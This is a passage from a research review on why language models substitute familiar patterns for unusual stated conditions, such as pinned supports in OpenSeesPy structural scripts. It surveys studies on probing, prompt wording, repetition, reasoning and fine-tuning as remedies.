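When Qwen failed, the share of attention its heads gave to the old values was 19.4 percentage points larger. To test the cause, Guo and colleagues removed the heads that favoured old values in Pythia-160M, a much smaller model that makes the same kind of error. This corrected 38.4% of the wrong answers, while removing random heads from the same layers corrected 8.7%. However, both values were in the prompt, so the experiment shows that a model can fail to use a condition it can read, but does not show that learned knowledge displaced that condition.

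*Steering Knowledge Selection Behaviours in LLMs via SAE-Based Representation Engineering* (2024) detected conflicts between the prompt and learned knowledge from the state of the model's middle layers. *Analysing the Residual Stream of Language Models Under Knowledge Conflicts* (2024) found no sign of such conflicts in the early layers, but found patterns that indicate whether the model will use the prompt or its learned knowledge. Detecting a conflict requires some trace of what the prompt said, but it doesn't show that the stated condition can be recovered.

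Rana's failures seem to have more than one cause. In 40% of them, the instruction lowered the forbidden word's probability by more than 10 points, but not enough to prevent the failure. In another 27%, the probability rose, so the model had still registered the instruction in some form. The probability changed little in the remaining third, and we can't tell from the data whether the model failed to read the instruction or read it but failed to use it.

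### What a probe can't tell

Ravulapalli and Chadha (2026), in *Decodable In-Context State and Model Output Across Training*, warn against concluding too much from a successful probe. To illustrate their mathematical counterexample, suppose a model is writing the line that specifies a structure's supports. It always gives "fixed" a score of 0, and it gives "pinned" a score of −1 if the prompt asks for pinned supports and −2 if it asks for fixed ones. "Fixed" has the higher score either way, so a model that takes the most probable option always writes it. A probe could recover the engineer's request perfectly from the model's state, but anyone could also read the request from the score for "pinned".

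In this example, the condition affects the output, raising the probability of the pinned version from 12% to 27%, but not by enough. A model that fails to follow a condition may therefore just be giving it too little weight against the prior, as in the earlier arithmetic with odds. The information need not be lost anywhere in the network.

Ravulapalli and Chadha tested for such a loss in Pythia-1.4B, using lists that assign tasks to names. On the fully trained model's wrong answers, a classifier that read the internal state did no better than one that read only the output scores. With 193 wrong answers and one new prompt template, the test was too small to rule out a loss, but it doesn't support the idea that the correct answer is present in the model's internal state until the last step and is then lost.

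A failed probe is also only weak evidence that the model's state lacks the information. *Effectiveness of Hidden-State Probes for Localizing Reasoning Failures* (2026) cites a study in which researchers changed a model's output by adding a pattern of numbers to its state. In 5 of 72 combinations of task and model, this worked even though none of three decoding methods could read the answer from the state.

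Researchers can also tell the two failures apart without examining the model's internals. *Read Before You Use* (2026) tested models that take both images and text by asking separate questions about the relevant evidence and then the main question. In 21–22% of cases, the models got at least one evidence question wrong and also got the main question wrong. In 29–32%, they got every evidence question right but still got the main question wrong. Some earlier examples fit the second group, including the model that treated "permanently infertile" rabbits as temporarily infertile. It had read the condition, since it argued against it.

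### From one word to a whole script

Of these experiments, the closest to an engineering script used ordinary Python code. Bae, Churchwell and colleagues (2025), in *That's Deprecated!*, had Llama 3 models with 1, 3 and 8 billion parameters solve programming problems. They then gave the models each problem again, adding that Python had removed a function or operator the model had used in its first solution. All three models kept using it in most cases, though the two larger ones avoided it more often than the smallest.

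On factual questions, size had the opposite effect. The 1B model accepted a false capital in 48% of cases, and the 8B model in fewer than 1%. Familiarity also mattered, as the 8B model accepted a false Olympic champion, a less familiar fact, in 77% of cases. If larger models resist false facts more but follow conditions on code better, results from factual questions may be a poor guide to how model size affects engineering scripts.

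Bae and colleagues also trained a probe on the factual questions to predict whether an answer would follow the prompt or the model's own knowledge. In the 8B model, it was right on up to 80.65% of the coding cases, which suggests that the two kinds of conflict have something in common inside the model. But the probe only predicts which source the code will follow, so it doesn't show whether the information that the function was gone was still available in the model. Changing the internal state made code follow the stated condition in only 6–24% of the cases where it previously hadn't. That is far less than the effect of one head on capitals in Pythia-1.4b, though the methods differ. Bae and colleagues did not trace which components caused the errors.

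None of these studies traces how a model processes a support, a load or a missing column when it writes a structural script. Their results make it plausible that a model can still represent such a condition in its late layers and yet write the common version, but they can't show how often this happens. The experiments that switch off or replace model components use models with at most 13 billion parameters, and most of these models are much older and weaker than GPT-6.1-Sol or Claude Opus 5.5.

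Long scripts add another difficulty because the model may write the support lines long after the prompt stated the condition. In one test on Pythia-160M, Guo and colleagues repaired the model's representation of an updated preference at the point where the user stated it. The repair corrected 92.8% of the errors when the question followed immediately, but only 8.7% when the rest of the conversation came first, including another mention of the old preference. Similarly, a mistaken "fixed" line in an engineering script could compete with the condition in the prompt as the model writes the rest.

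Newer models can also lose track of conditions in long inputs. Guo and colleagues gave GPT-5.6 Sol and Claude Opus 4.8 logs of 2,048 warehouse or software operations and asked about the current state. GPT-5.6 Sol answered 9 of 40 questions correctly and Claude Opus 4.8 answered 18, but both got all 40 right when the prompt listed the final state. The test required tracking many changes, whereas most structural specifications state each condition only once.

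The methods for one-word answers could apply almost directly to a pinned support. A researcher could stop an open model's script just before the digit that specifies pinned or fixed and compare the model's scores for 0 and 1. The researcher could then replace the outputs of individual components with those from a prompt that is identical except that it says "fixed" instead of "pinned". Repeating this for the first and the twentieth support would show whether the influence of "pinned" weakens as the script gets longer. An extra support under a free end would be harder to study, because the error is a whole line that should not exist, and it may be determined well before the model writes the line's first character.

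## How far does the wording of the prompt help?

The cleanest test of whether prompt wording helps comes from Kourani and colleagues, who repeated their experiment on reversed and shuffled business processes with a strict-adherence prompt. This prompt told the model to disregard its background knowledge and rely fully on the input. Clear reversions to the standard process fell from 27 to 13 out of 80 for text and from 20 to 10 out of 80 for event logs.

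The effect differed greatly between models. Each model received eight unusual descriptions and eight unusual logs. The table shows how often each model reverted, counted from the published scores.

| Model | Text, ordinary → strict prompt | Logs, ordinary → strict prompt |
| --- | --- | --- |
| o3 | 3 → 0 | 3 → 0 |
| o4-mini | 1 → 0 | 1 → 0 |
| Qwen3 | 4 → 1 | 2 → 0 |
| Grok 3 Mini | 3 → 1 | 1 → 0 |
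| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 2 → 0 | 3 → 2 |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 6 → 2 | 4 → 3 |
| Kimi K2 | 2 → 2 | 3 → 2 |
| Grok 3 | 2 → 1 | 3 → 3 |
| Command R | 2 → 2 | 0 → 0 |
| GPT-4.1 nano | 2 → 4 | 0 → 0 |

OpenAI's o3 stopped reverting altogether, while xAI's Grok 3 (grok-3-fast) went from five reversions to four. Each model gave only one output per case, so a change of one or two reversions could easily be due to chance.

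A strict prompt can move models away from the familiar process without bringing them closer to the requested one. All ten models had reverted when given the reversed description of the booking system. The strict prompt lowered their average similarity to the standard process from 0.45 to 0.22, but their similarity to the reversed process, which the prompt described, also fell slightly, from 0.13 to 0.09.

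On the standard descriptions, the strict prompt hardly changed the average similarity over all ten models (0.53 to 0.56 for text, 0.75 to 0.73 for logs). Qwen3's average dropped from 0.73 to 0.46, but Kimi K2's rose from 0.46 to 0.75. These changes look more like variation between single outputs than a sign that the strict prompt generally lowers similarity.

### Telling the model which source to trust

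A strict prompt might work partly because it tells the model that the odd condition is not a typo. *Recitation over Reasoning* (Yan, Xu and colleagues, 2025) tested this with 158 pairs of simple problems in Chinese. In one original problem, two cars start 300 km apart and drive towards each other, and the question is when they meet. In the altered version, they drive in opposite directions, so they never meet. The researchers ran each problem five times, with and without a notice that the problem was correct as written and should be taken literally.

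The notice raised scores on the altered problems by only about 5 points on average, leaving them about 47 points below scores on the originals. OpenAI's o1 gained more than most, rising from 29.9% to 41.0%. Gemini 2.0 Pro gained 11 points on the altered problems, but its score on the originals fell from 81.9% to 44.4%. Yan and colleagues found that models given the notice often became too literal. When asked whether a game was fair, for example, they questioned the definition of fairness and would not answer. Correcting supposed typos therefore explains only a small part of the problem for these models, which date from early 2025 or earlier.

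Instructions about which source to trust had a much larger effect in a test with short factual answers. *FutureBench* (Lai and Huang, 2026) asked six models 3,629 questions about news events and supplied a passage with each question. Some passages contained a planted false answer. For events before its training cutoff, o4-mini repeated the planted answer in 33.9% of cases with the ordinary prompt, which let it give the answer it believed, and in 87.0% with a prompt that told it to check the passage and then answer from it. Most of the increase came from questions that o4-mini could answer correctly without any passage. Following the passage was a mistake in this test, but engineers want a model to follow a specification in this way.

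That prompt told the model both to give the passage priority and to check it. Lai and Huang tested the first instruction with and without the second on 902 questions about later events. The priority instruction alone raised the share of planted answers in all five models, for instance from 82.3% to 97.3% in o4-mini and from 90.7% to 96.7% in Llama 4 Maverick. Adding the instruction to check lowered the share from that level in all five, to 95.6% in o4-mini and 79.2% in Llama. The prompts also differed in other wording, so the comparison is not exact, but it suggests that an engineer should say that the description takes priority without also asking the model to judge whether it is trustworthy.

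### Written rules in engineering tests

Liang and colleagues gave GPT-4o written rules about structures, such as counting the columns and comparing the number with the description. With the rules, the number of correct scripts rose from five to eight out of ten on the frame with two storeys in one bay and one storey in the other. On a frame with beams extending past both columns, it rose from seven to ten out of ten with a rule about the sign of a distributed load. The samples are so small that, even if the rules had no effect, chance would produce gaps at least this large about one time in three for the first frame and one time in five for the second.

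Most of the rules told GPT-4o how to work something out, such as which sign to use when an element runs from right to left, so they are better evidence about spatial reasoning and conventions than about models replacing an unusual design with a familiar one. An exception is the rule against diagonal elements unless the problem mentions diagonal members. It would block the braces that GPT-4o and Llama-3.3 added to plain frames in the later tests by Geng and colleagues.

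Liang and colleagues also warn that too many instructions can confuse a model, and that ambiguous ones may be worse than none. They did not test this, but *Deconstructing Instruction-Following* (2026) reports that nearly all models followed a smaller share of the constraints once a prompt contained more than 15.

The largest improvement in an engineering study came from supplying missing definitions. Lee and Lee (2025), in *A Large Language Model as an Assistant for Software-Independent Structural Analytical Model*, uploaded the tables of a building model to GPT-4o and gave it 11 tasks, five times each. Without help, it succeeded in 20% of the runs. With a system prompt (instructions that apply to the whole conversation) and a file describing how the tables refer to each other, it succeeded in 91%. The system prompt explained that columns are vertical, beams are horizontal and the ground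 floor is at height zero. GPT-4o then counted the columns on the first floor correctly in all five runs, up from one. Nothing in these tasks pulled the model towards a more common structure, so the improvement does not show how well a prompt can prevent substitution.

The MOOSE study mentioned earlier, *False Summit and Silent Drift* (Chiang and He, 2026), comes closer. In it, a newcomer to simulation used GPT and Claude to model graphene growth in a reactor. When the prompts didn't specify the transport term, both assistants used the familiar one for incompressible flow, which is wrong when the gas density varies fourfold. In another condition, the prompts included four pieces of physics from the literature, phrased as orders. One was that species transport must use ∇·(ρ**u**Y), where ρ is the gas density, **u** the velocity and Y the mass fraction of the substance. The last and hardest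 stage then took two prompts instead of 23 with GPT, and four instead of 11 with Claude.

According to Chiang and He, the assistants followed these statements more closely when they were written as orders than as background information. They don't give separate counts for that comparison, and the prompt counts come from a single project in which the GPT version changed partway through. But writing the statements as orders takes little effort. "Use ∇·(ρ**u**Y)" leaves the model much less to infer than "The gas is compressible". With the second wording, the model has to infer which equation it needs, and a habit from training can take over at that step.

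Errors remained even with the orders. Claude's version of the transport model included the density in the flow term but left it out of the diffusion term, which the order had not mentioned. Another of the four orders stated that hydrogen takes part in etching (removing graphene from the surface), but Claude's first complete file for the last stage had no hydrogen etching. This second error contradicts an explicit condition, though leaving something out is not necessarily the same as returning to a common version.

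### One prompt written three ways

To see what different techniques change, take this invented request:

> Write an OpenSeesPy script for a frame with two 4 m columns and a 6 m girder. The column bases are pinned. The girder carries 10 kN/m.

(A real request would also need the stiffness of the members.) An engineer who expects the model to write fixed bases could name the departure from the norm:

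> Write an OpenSeesPy script for a frame with two 4 m columns and a 6 m girder. The column bases are pinned, not fixed as in most frames of this kind. This is deliberate. Follow this description even where it differs from common practice. The girder carries 10 kN/m.

Another option is to replace the prose with a list and restate the unusual condition at the end:

```
Nodes (m):  1 (0, 0)   2 (0, 4)   3 (6, 0)   4 (6, 4)
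Columns:    1-2, 3-4
Girder:     2-4
Supports:   node 1: x held, y held, rotation free
            node 3: x held, y held, rotation free
Load:       10 kN/m downwards on the girder

Write an OpenSeesPy script for this frame.
Nodes 1 and 3 must be free to rotate.
```

Or the engineer could keep the original wording and give the model a place to report problems:

> Write an OpenSeesPy script for a frame with two 4 m columns and a 6 m girder. The column bases are pinned. The girder carries 10 kN/m. After the script, add a section called "Departures" that lists anything in the script that differs from this description and anything you had to assume. If there is nothing to list, write "none".

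The prompt that names the departure makes the unusual condition harder to mistake for an oversight, but it also introduces the word "fixed". The list leaves the model less to translate, because "rotation free" corresponds directly to the 0 at the end of a support line. The request for a "Departures" section could make a substitution easier to notice, but it doesn't make the pinned bases any clearer. None of the studies discussed here compared such prompts for a structural model, so the evidence for each technique comes from other tasks.

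### Naming or forbidding the common version

There is some evidence that mentioning the familiar version can backfire. Rana tested instructions that forbade the word Qwen2.5-7B would normally choose. In 1,004 of the prompts, the forbidden word had a probability below 20% before the instruction was added. The model's most probable answer still contained the word in 62 of them, and in those 62 the instruction had raised the word's probability by 41 percentage points on average. Some rise is to be expected, since these are the cases that went wrong, but one this large suggests that the instruction itself sometimes put the word into the answer. An engineer who writes "not fixed" would therefore run a small risk of prompting the model to write "fixed" when it was going to write "pinned" anyway. The model in this test is small and old, though.

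A similar effect occurs with images. In *Vision Language Models are Biased*, Vo, Dang and colleagues (2025) showed five models altered versions of familiar things, such as an Adidas logo with four stripes, and asked them to count. The models were right 17% of the time on average, and about three quarters of their answers matched the familiar number. Printing the familiar name on the image lowered accuracy by 2 to 6 percentage points. Removing the background, such as the shoe around the logo, raised accuracy by 21 points. If this carries over to text, describing an unusual structure by its parts, without naming the common type it resembles, may help.

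Forbidding the wrong result can also work less well than asking for the right one. *When Verifiable Counts Depend on Wording* (Zhan, Hu and colleagues, 2026) reports tests in which models had to answer 100 short questions in an exact number of words. The table shows how often 11 models, including GPT-5.5 and Claude Opus 4.8, used the right number of words, averaged over three runs per question.

| Wording, for a required length of N words | Correct length |
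| --- | --- |
| Answer using exactly N words | 49.5% |
| Do not fail to answer using exactly N words | 50.1% |
| Avoid giving an answer that is not exactly N words | 46.9% |
| Do not use more or fewer than N words | 39.0% |
| Avoid using any number of words other than N | 28.9% |

Negative wording did no harm as long as the sentence still contained the phrase "exactly N words". Across nine of the models, compliance with a positive instruction dropped from 54.9% to 36.7% when it gave the number only at the end of the sentence. The effect went in a different direction for a required data format, so these results don't support a general rule against negatives. They do support writing "the bases are pinned" rather than "avoid any support other than a pinned one".

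Naming the departure is still clearly better when the model might take the condition for a mistake, although even an explicit statement can fail. Jang and colleagues told a model about "permanently infertile" rabbits, and it treated them as "temporarily infertile". Kourani and colleagues' strict-adherence prompt may be a reasonable compromise, since it gives the input priority without describing the standard process. An engineer could likewise write that the pinned bases are deliberate and leave out the word "fixed".

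### Repeating the condition

Most of the evidence that a reminder helps comes from formatting tasks. In *Did You Forget What I Asked?*, Mittal (2026) combined formatting constraints, such as a required closing phrase, with questions, arithmetic problems or articles to summarise. Three models, o4-mini, DeepSeek-V3.1 and Llama-3.3 70B, received over 8,000 prompts in total. They met the constraint in 67–88% of cases when it was in the running text, and in 90–100% when the prompt set it apart under a heading marked "important" and ended with a reminder.

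Part of that gain probably came from giving the model less to do. The ordinary prompts asked for a piece of writing as well as the added task, whereas the prompts with the reminder dropped the piece of writing. This may also be why the models often did better with a reminder and an extra task than with the original request alone.

The models tended to miss constraints that applied at one point late in the answer, such as the closing phrase, more often than those that applied throughout, such as a ban on commas. This is only suggestive, because there were just six prompts for each kind of constraint. But a pinned support is similar to the closing phrase, since it affects only a line or two of a long script.

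A simpler method is to send the whole prompt twice. A language model processes a prompt from left to right, so when "pinned" comes late, the model has already processed the description of the frame without it. In the second copy, every word can draw on the complete first copy. *Prompt Repetition Improves Non-Reasoning LLMs* (Leviathan, Kalman and Matias, 2025) tested this on seven models. When the models did not reason step by step, repetition significantly improved results in 47 of 70 combinations of model and test and harmed none. Padding the prompt to the same length with full stops did not help. The largest gains came from tasks that depend on locating one item. Gemini 2.0 Flash-Lite, for example, found the 25th name in a list of 50 in 97% of cases with repetition and 21% without it.

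When the models reasoned step by step, repeating the prompt improved five results, worsened one and left 22 tied. Leviathan and colleagues expected this, because models that reason often begin by repeating parts of the request themselves. Later gains on ordinary tests were also modest. In *Replay Before You Reply* (2026), repeating the question raised the average score of Qwen2.5-32B by 3.1 points when it had to answer directly and by 0.7 points with the default prompts. In *PARTREP* (2026), a 3-billion-parameter Qwen model gained about 1.6 points on average, but its score on a broad knowledge test fell from 62.5% to 60.3%. In none of these tests did the repeated text conflict with something the model had learned. A second copy of "pinned" also adds little new evidence, so it should affect the answer less than the first.

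The evidence on where to put a condition is mixed, despite the advice to restate it at the end. *Deconstructing Instruction-Following* found that Llama, Qwen3 and DeepSeek models followed constraints near the start of a list more reliably, while Claude and Gemini models did better with later ones. *Large Language Models Can Follow Instructions, But Not Many at Once* (2026) shuffled the order of the constraints in every prompt and found that position explained less than 0.1% of the variation in compliance. An engineer who doesn't know how a particular model behaves can state the condition at both the start and the end.

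### Lists and worked examples

The comparison of prose with structured input comes mainly from Kourani and colleagues, whose models reverted 40 times with text and 30 times with event logs across both prompts. However, each log presented the process in a different form, rather than setting out the same sentences as a list. The strict prompt helped more with reversed logs, where it raised the average similarity to the requested process from 0.32 to 0.48, than with reversed text, where similarity rose only from 0.46 to 0.47. For the shuffled processes, it raised similarity with text (from 0.21 to 0.37) but not with logs. A list therefore seems sensible for a frame, mainly because it removes steps in which the model could go wrong, but it would not by itself stop a model that recognises the frame from completing it in the usual way.

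Worked examples clearly help a model write valid code, as the failures without them in Liu and colleagues' beam tests showed. They also seem to help with unfamiliar wording. *Assessment of the potential of emerging large language models in structural analysis* (Orris and Ssegawa, 2025), an undergraduate research report from Makerere University, tested GPT-4 on 90 beam problems and 90 reworded versions. With worked examples, GPT-4 solved 93.3% of the originals and 82.3% of the reworded ones, compared with 88.9% and 75.9% without. But rewording a problem doesn't make the beam itself unusual. Yan and colleagues came closer to testing unusual specifications by using altered problems as the worked examples, which only slightly improved results on other altered problems.

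An example in the prompt may also set a new default. Liang and colleagues put the same solved frame in every prompt, with both supports written as `ops.fix(…, 1, 1, 1)`. Their test frames all had fixed supports too, so copying those digits was always right. For a frame with pinned bases, the same example would give the model two instances of the more common fixed support just before it had to write pinned ones. The example may also explain why GPT-4o produced a frame with too few bays. An engineer could choose an example with pinned supports, or use two examples with different supports so that the model has to rely on the description. Neither Liang and colleagues nor Orris and Ssegawa report testing this.

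### A place to report a mismatch

Sometimes a model recognises an unusual condition and rejects it, as with the infertile rabbits. If the prompt asks only for a script, the model has nowhere to mention this except in a comment. If the prompt also asks for a "Departures" section, the model can report the decision there, and the engineer can still use the script.

In the nearest test of this idea, by Lai and Huang, models often declined to answer when the prompt asked for a check. All the main prompts in the study allowed the reply "NOT_SUPPORTED", but this one also told the model to use it whenever the passage was insufficient or unreliable. On true passages, GPT-5.1's accuracy fell from 92.3% to 62.5%, and nearly all of the lost answers became "NOT_SUPPORTED". For more recent events, the same prompt stopped Claude 3.7 Sonnet from repeating 247 planted answers, but the model gave the correct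 answer in only four of those cases and declined to answer in the other 243.

In that test the report replaced the answer, but a "Departures" section accompanies the script, so after a false alarm the engineer would lose a minute of reading and still have the script. The section would not help if the model wrote the wrong digit for a pinned support without noticing. It would then put "none" in the section, and an engineer who trusted that might be less likely to check the support lines.

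## Do instruction-following, reasoning and further training help?

Instruction training is meant to make models do what a prompt asks, so substitutions might become rarer as it improves. Part of this training is a form of reinforcement learning. The model writes several answers, and training makes answers like the ones that passed more probable. A program can score the answers if it can check the instruction. For instructions such as "keep a friendly tone", another language model can grade the answers against a list of criteria. Xu, Chen and colleagues (2026) point out in *ComplexIF* that the main benchmarks for instruction following also supply material for training it.

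### What the benchmarks measure

IFEval, published in 2023, became the standard test of instruction following. Its 541 prompts contain 25 types of instruction that a program can check. *Diagnosing and Correcting Reward Hacking in Verifiable Instruction Following* (2026) gives response length, keywords and output format as examples. According to *The Compliance Gap* (2026), leading models at first broke 20–40% of the formatting instructions. Newer models score almost perfectly, so IFEval no longer distinguishes between them. IFBench (2025) added 58 types of constraint and keeps its training and test constraints separate to measure how well models follow constraints they weren't trained on.

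ComplexIF makes the task harder by spreading one to three of the IFBench constraints over a conversation. The best of 14 models, Gemini 3.1 Pro, met every constraint in 48.4% of these tasks, and the average was 25.1%. On average, the models passed 33.4% of tasks with one constraint, 20.5% with two and 12.5% with three. They met early constraints as often as late ones, so they were not forgetting the early ones. Each constraint was about as hard as before, but with more of them the models were more likely to miss at least one, as in the earlier example of a script with 20 supports.

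Otherwise these scores are little evidence about substitution. A typical ComplexIF constraint requires a certain keyword at an exact position in the text. That takes precise control, but models have no strong habit of putting the word somewhere else. They did far better on the kinds of conditions users ordinarily state, such as keeping to a persona, and met 90.6% of them. *LIFT* (2026), another benchmark, found that the leading models score near the maximum on document structure and the number of emojis, while their scores for lists, tables, code snippets and letter case vary more. None of these results show whether the supports in a script are the ones the engineer specified.

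*The Compliance Gap* notes that such tests can only measure instructions whose effect is visible in the output. A pinned support is visible, because a program could check for it by reading the last digit of the support line. A test like IFEval for supports would be easy to write, but none of the benchmarks discussed here includes support conditions.

Tests with false or invented input come closer. In *Do LLMs Make More Mistakes If They Do Not Believe the Input Data?* (2026), models turned structured data into text, and a judge model rated the texts from false data only 0.05 points lower on a five-point scale than those from true data, though a second judge model found an effect three to four times as large. In *Three Regimes of Context-Parametric Conflict*, four of five models followed a single stated source in at least 94% of cases. But *Task Matters* (2025) found that conflicts between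 the input and a model's learned knowledge do little harm in tasks that need little of that knowledge and much more in tasks that need a lot. Writing a structural script probably belongs in the second group, since the model has to use what it has learned about mechanics and OpenSeesPy.

### Instructions that go against a habit

In *Inverse IFEval*, Zhang, Lei and colleagues (2025) tested models on instructions that contradict habits acquired in training. Their 1,012 questions, half in Chinese and half in English, ask for things like code without comments, ten pieces of advice without a list or separate paragraphs, or wrong answers to easy questions. They argue that people who write example answers for training follow an idealised style. Training a model to follow instructions therefore also gives it new defaults, which later instructions have to overcome.

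OpenAI's o3 scored highest, at about 76% in both languages. The ordinary version of Qwen3-235B ranked fifth on IFEval but 15th on this test, so a model can follow instructions well in general and still return to its habits when an instruction conflicts with them. Most of the habits concern style and format, though, and the test doesn't measure how often engineers' requests conflict with them.

### Are larger models better?

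Kourani and colleagues found no direct link between a model's size and how well it followed the reversed and shuffled processes. They estimate that o4-mini has 60 billion parameters and Gemini 2.5 Pro has 1,500 billion. Yet with the ordinary prompt, o4-mini's average similarity to the requested process was 0.64 for reversed descriptions and 0.50 for shuffled ones, compared with 0.33 and 0.11 for Gemini. GPT-4.1 nano, the smallest model by their estimates, did poorly on both (0.21 and 0.18). A very small model may be too weak to build the diagram, whatever process the prompt describes.

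Comparing models from different companies doesn't isolate the effect of size, because the models differ in other ways and most of their sizes are guesses. Within one family, larger models did better on *Inverse IFEval*. The ordinary version of Qwen3 scored 30% in English with 30 billion parameters and 40% with 235 billion. On ComplexIF, going from 4 to 27 billion parameters raised Qwen3.5's score by about seven points. But larger models have usually memorized more, and on the altered riddles mentioned earlier, Claude Opus 4.6 scored half as high as the smaller Haiku 4.5. Size therefore seems to improve instruction-following in general, but may make the familiar version harder to displace when the model has memorized it.

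### Room to notice and room to explain away

Reasoning before the answer lets a model list the conditions and compare its draft with them. On ComplexIF, this had a larger effect than model size, raising the score of the 27-billion-parameter Qwen3.5 from 22.3% to 37.6% and that of the 9-billion-parameter version from 16.0% to 28.0%. It also lengthened answers from about 700 tokens to 5,300–6,100.

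Reasoning versions also scored higher on *Inverse IFEval* overall, but the gains were very uneven. The table shows the two versions of Qwen3-235B, averaged over both languages.

| Type of instruction | Ordinary version | Reasoning version |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Give deliberately wrong answers | 21% | 77% |
| Avoid the usual formatting | 30% | 63% |
| Answer against known facts | 51% | 68% |
| Solve a problem that resembles a classic one | 52% | 52% |
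| Point out that the question is faulty | 40% | 11% |
| All eight types | 42% | 62% |

Reasoning made no difference in the fourth row, which is the closest to substitution, although it did help the smaller Qwen3-30B, which went from 44% to 54%. In the fifth row, reasoning made results worse. One question in that row asks how many televisions two workshops assemble in 20 days if one makes 36 a day and the other makes 40. The answer is 1,520, but the options run from 1,516 to 1,519, so a good reply would say that none of them is right.

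The process experiment also gives mixed results. Of the ten models that Kourani and colleagues tested, five are reasoning models and four are not; this comparison excludes Qwen3, which exists in both forms. With the ordinary prompt, the reasoning models went back to the standard process in 27 of 80 cases and the non-reasoning models in 14 of 64. With the strict-adherence prompt, the reasoning models did so in only eight cases, while the non-reasoning models stayed at 14. Perhaps reasoning helps a model apply an instruction about which source to trust, and helps less without one. However, the groups are small, and two of the four non-reasoning models often produced output too poor to resemble any version of the process.

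Jang and colleagues found the clearest evidence against reasoning as a remedy. They gave their altered puzzles to ordinary models and to reasoning versions of the same models, then used a judge model to check whether the early part of each solution reflected the conditions in the prompt.

| Ordinary → reasoning | Solution reflected the conditions | Correct answer |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Qwen3-32B | 84% → 96% | 68% → 37% |
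| Qwen3-235B | 86% → 97% | 65% → 38% |
| DeepSeek V3 → R1 | 80% → 97% | 54% → 51% |
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet | 89% → 80% | 73% → 53% |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 94% → 94% | 66% → 66% |
| Qwen2.5-32B → QwQ-32B | 73% → 98% | 30% → 38% |

With reasoning, both Qwen3 models recognized the conditions more often but then followed them less often. We would expect this if their reasoning led them to drop a condition they had already understood, as with the infertile rabbits.

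The altered maths problems showed a similar drop, but the faulty official answers weaken that part of the evidence.

Stopping the reasoning early helped on these problems. With a limit of 2,000 tokens, Qwen3-32B solved 42.0% of those based on the MATH500 collection, up from 30.6%. But its score on the original problems fell from 85.5% to 68.0%. Most of an engineer's requests are ordinary, so a general limit on reasoning would do more harm than good.

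Nguyen, Shojaee and colleagues (2026) found evidence to the contrary in *Why Do Reasoning Models Lose Coverage?* They studied small models that had learned to reason by training on the output of DeepSeek's larger ones, and forced the first word of the models' reasoning. Starting with "Okay" led to longer reasoning with more checking, and improved performance on counterfactual arithmetic, such as addition in base 7, by up to 60%.

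One example from Nguyen and colleagues is 66 + 50 in base 7, which uses only the digits 0 to 6. In the left column, 6 + 5 makes eleven, which is one seven and four left over, so the answer is 146. Without the forced opening, the 8-billion-parameter model correctly worked out that it should write down 4 and carry 1, but then answered 116, the ordinary decimal sum. Nguyen and colleagues present this as too little reasoning, but it also looks very much like a substitution, similar to GPT-4 spelling out the right letters and then writing a more common word. With the forced opening "Okay", the model added the numbers directly, converted them to decimal as a check (48 + 35 = 83), and got 146 both ways.

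The same opening hurt performance on simple factual questions. Asked for the capital of Greece, a 1.5-billion-parameter model first listed Athens among the candidates, went back and forth between them for a page, and then answered Thessaloniki.

These results may differ because the tasks give the extra reasoning different things to work on. Working in base 7 takes several steps, and a check can show that the familiar answer is wrong. In the altered puzzles, the unusual condition makes the problem trivial, so a model trained on hard problems may treat the condition as a mistake. A pinned support requires only one digit in the script, and it is common enough that a model is unlikely to treat it as a mistake. Reasoning should therefore help with pinned supports more often than it hurts, provided the model compares the script with the prompt. It looks riskier for a structure that seems wrong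 at first sight, such as a beam with nothing under its right half.

Even this is hard to predict for a particular model. OpenAI's o4-mini was among the best at following unusual processes, yet it solved only 29.5% of the altered puzzles, the lowest score in the comparison. *Beware of Reasoning Overconfidence* (2025) reports that models with short reasoning rarely corrected their first answers, even when prompted to reconsider, whereas models with long reasoning corrected theirs much more often. That supports letting a model reason at length, but the paper's tasks did not include stated conditions that conflicted with familiar ones.

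### Training on engineering models

An engineering firm could also train a model further on structural scripts. In *Rethinking Scientific Modeling*, Jiang, Lin and colleagues (2026) built a dataset for this purpose, called CivilInstruct. Its 10,912 samples include commands from the OpenSeesPy documentation, complete building models, and real error messages with explanations of how to fix them. The researchers first trained three small models to imitate the samples, then used reinforcement learning with a score based on the format (5%), whether the necessary commands were present (25%) and the result of running the script (70%).

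Their benchmark, MBEval (BMEval in parts of the paper), contains 128 buildings. A script passes the strict test if it runs, reports that the building meets the design rules, and calculates the building's natural period (the time it takes to sway back and forth once) within 30% of a reference value. The table shows how often at least one of five attempts succeeded.

| Model | Script runs | Passes the strict test |
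| --- | --- | --- |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 79.3% | 18.8% |
| Seed-Coder-8B | 21.1% | 0.8% |
| Seed-Coder-8B after training | 97.3% | 77.1% |

This is an impressive improvement for an 8-billion-parameter model, and it would remove most of the syntax errors that dominated the frame tests. But it gives no evidence about how the model handles unusual specifications. The generated buildings are regular frames with three to seven storeys, and the script-writing instructions always specify fully fixed bases. Compliance is tested by searching the output for words such as "pass" or "satisfy". The reference periods come from empirical formulas, which describe typical buildings, so a correct model of an unusual building could fail the comparison.

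The training might even make substitution more likely, because a model trained on thousands of fixed bases and no pinned ones has a stronger prior for fixed bases than before. The scoring would do little to correct this. A complete, well-formatted script that runs but gets the period wrong by more than 40% would still score 0.05 + 0.25 + 0.7 × 0.7 = 0.79 out of 1. Jiang and colleagues did not test pinned bases, so this is only a prediction, but it would be simple to check. The remedy would also be simple, since a program can generate training examples of the same frame with either kind of support.

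### Training on prompts that contradict what the model knows

Other researchers deliberately create training data in which the prompt contradicts the model's knowledge. *Faithfulness-QA* (2026) offers 99,094 such question-and-answer samples, made by replacing names in the source passage. A model can answer that Paris is the capital of France without reading a passage that says so, but if the passage names another city, the model has to rely on the passage to give the answer the training rewards.

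Similarly, training a model on frames with fixed supports can't teach it to read the word "fixed", because it would write fixed supports anyway.

How the training samples are combined also matters. *Rethinking Faithfulness in LLMs* (2026) looked at training that teaches a model to answer when a passage contains enough information and to decline when it doesn't. When the two kinds of passage came from different datasets, the models seemed to learn which dataset a question resembled. In one such case, Llama-3.1-8B answered 81.8% of the answerable questions correctly but was poor at declining the others. Models mostly did best when the training paired each question with both kinds of passage.

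For structural models, this suggests training on pairs of prompts that differ only in the support. If all the pinned examples were beams and all the fixed ones were building frames, the model could learn to choose the support from the type of structure, which is what the training is meant to correct.

### Giving the prompt more weight while the model writes

Context-aware decoding needs no training. *Trusting Your Evidence* (2023) introduced it as a way to make a model rely more on the text it has been given. The software runs the model twice for every token, once with that text and once without it, and combines the two scores:

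adjusted score = (1 + α) × score with the text − α × score without it

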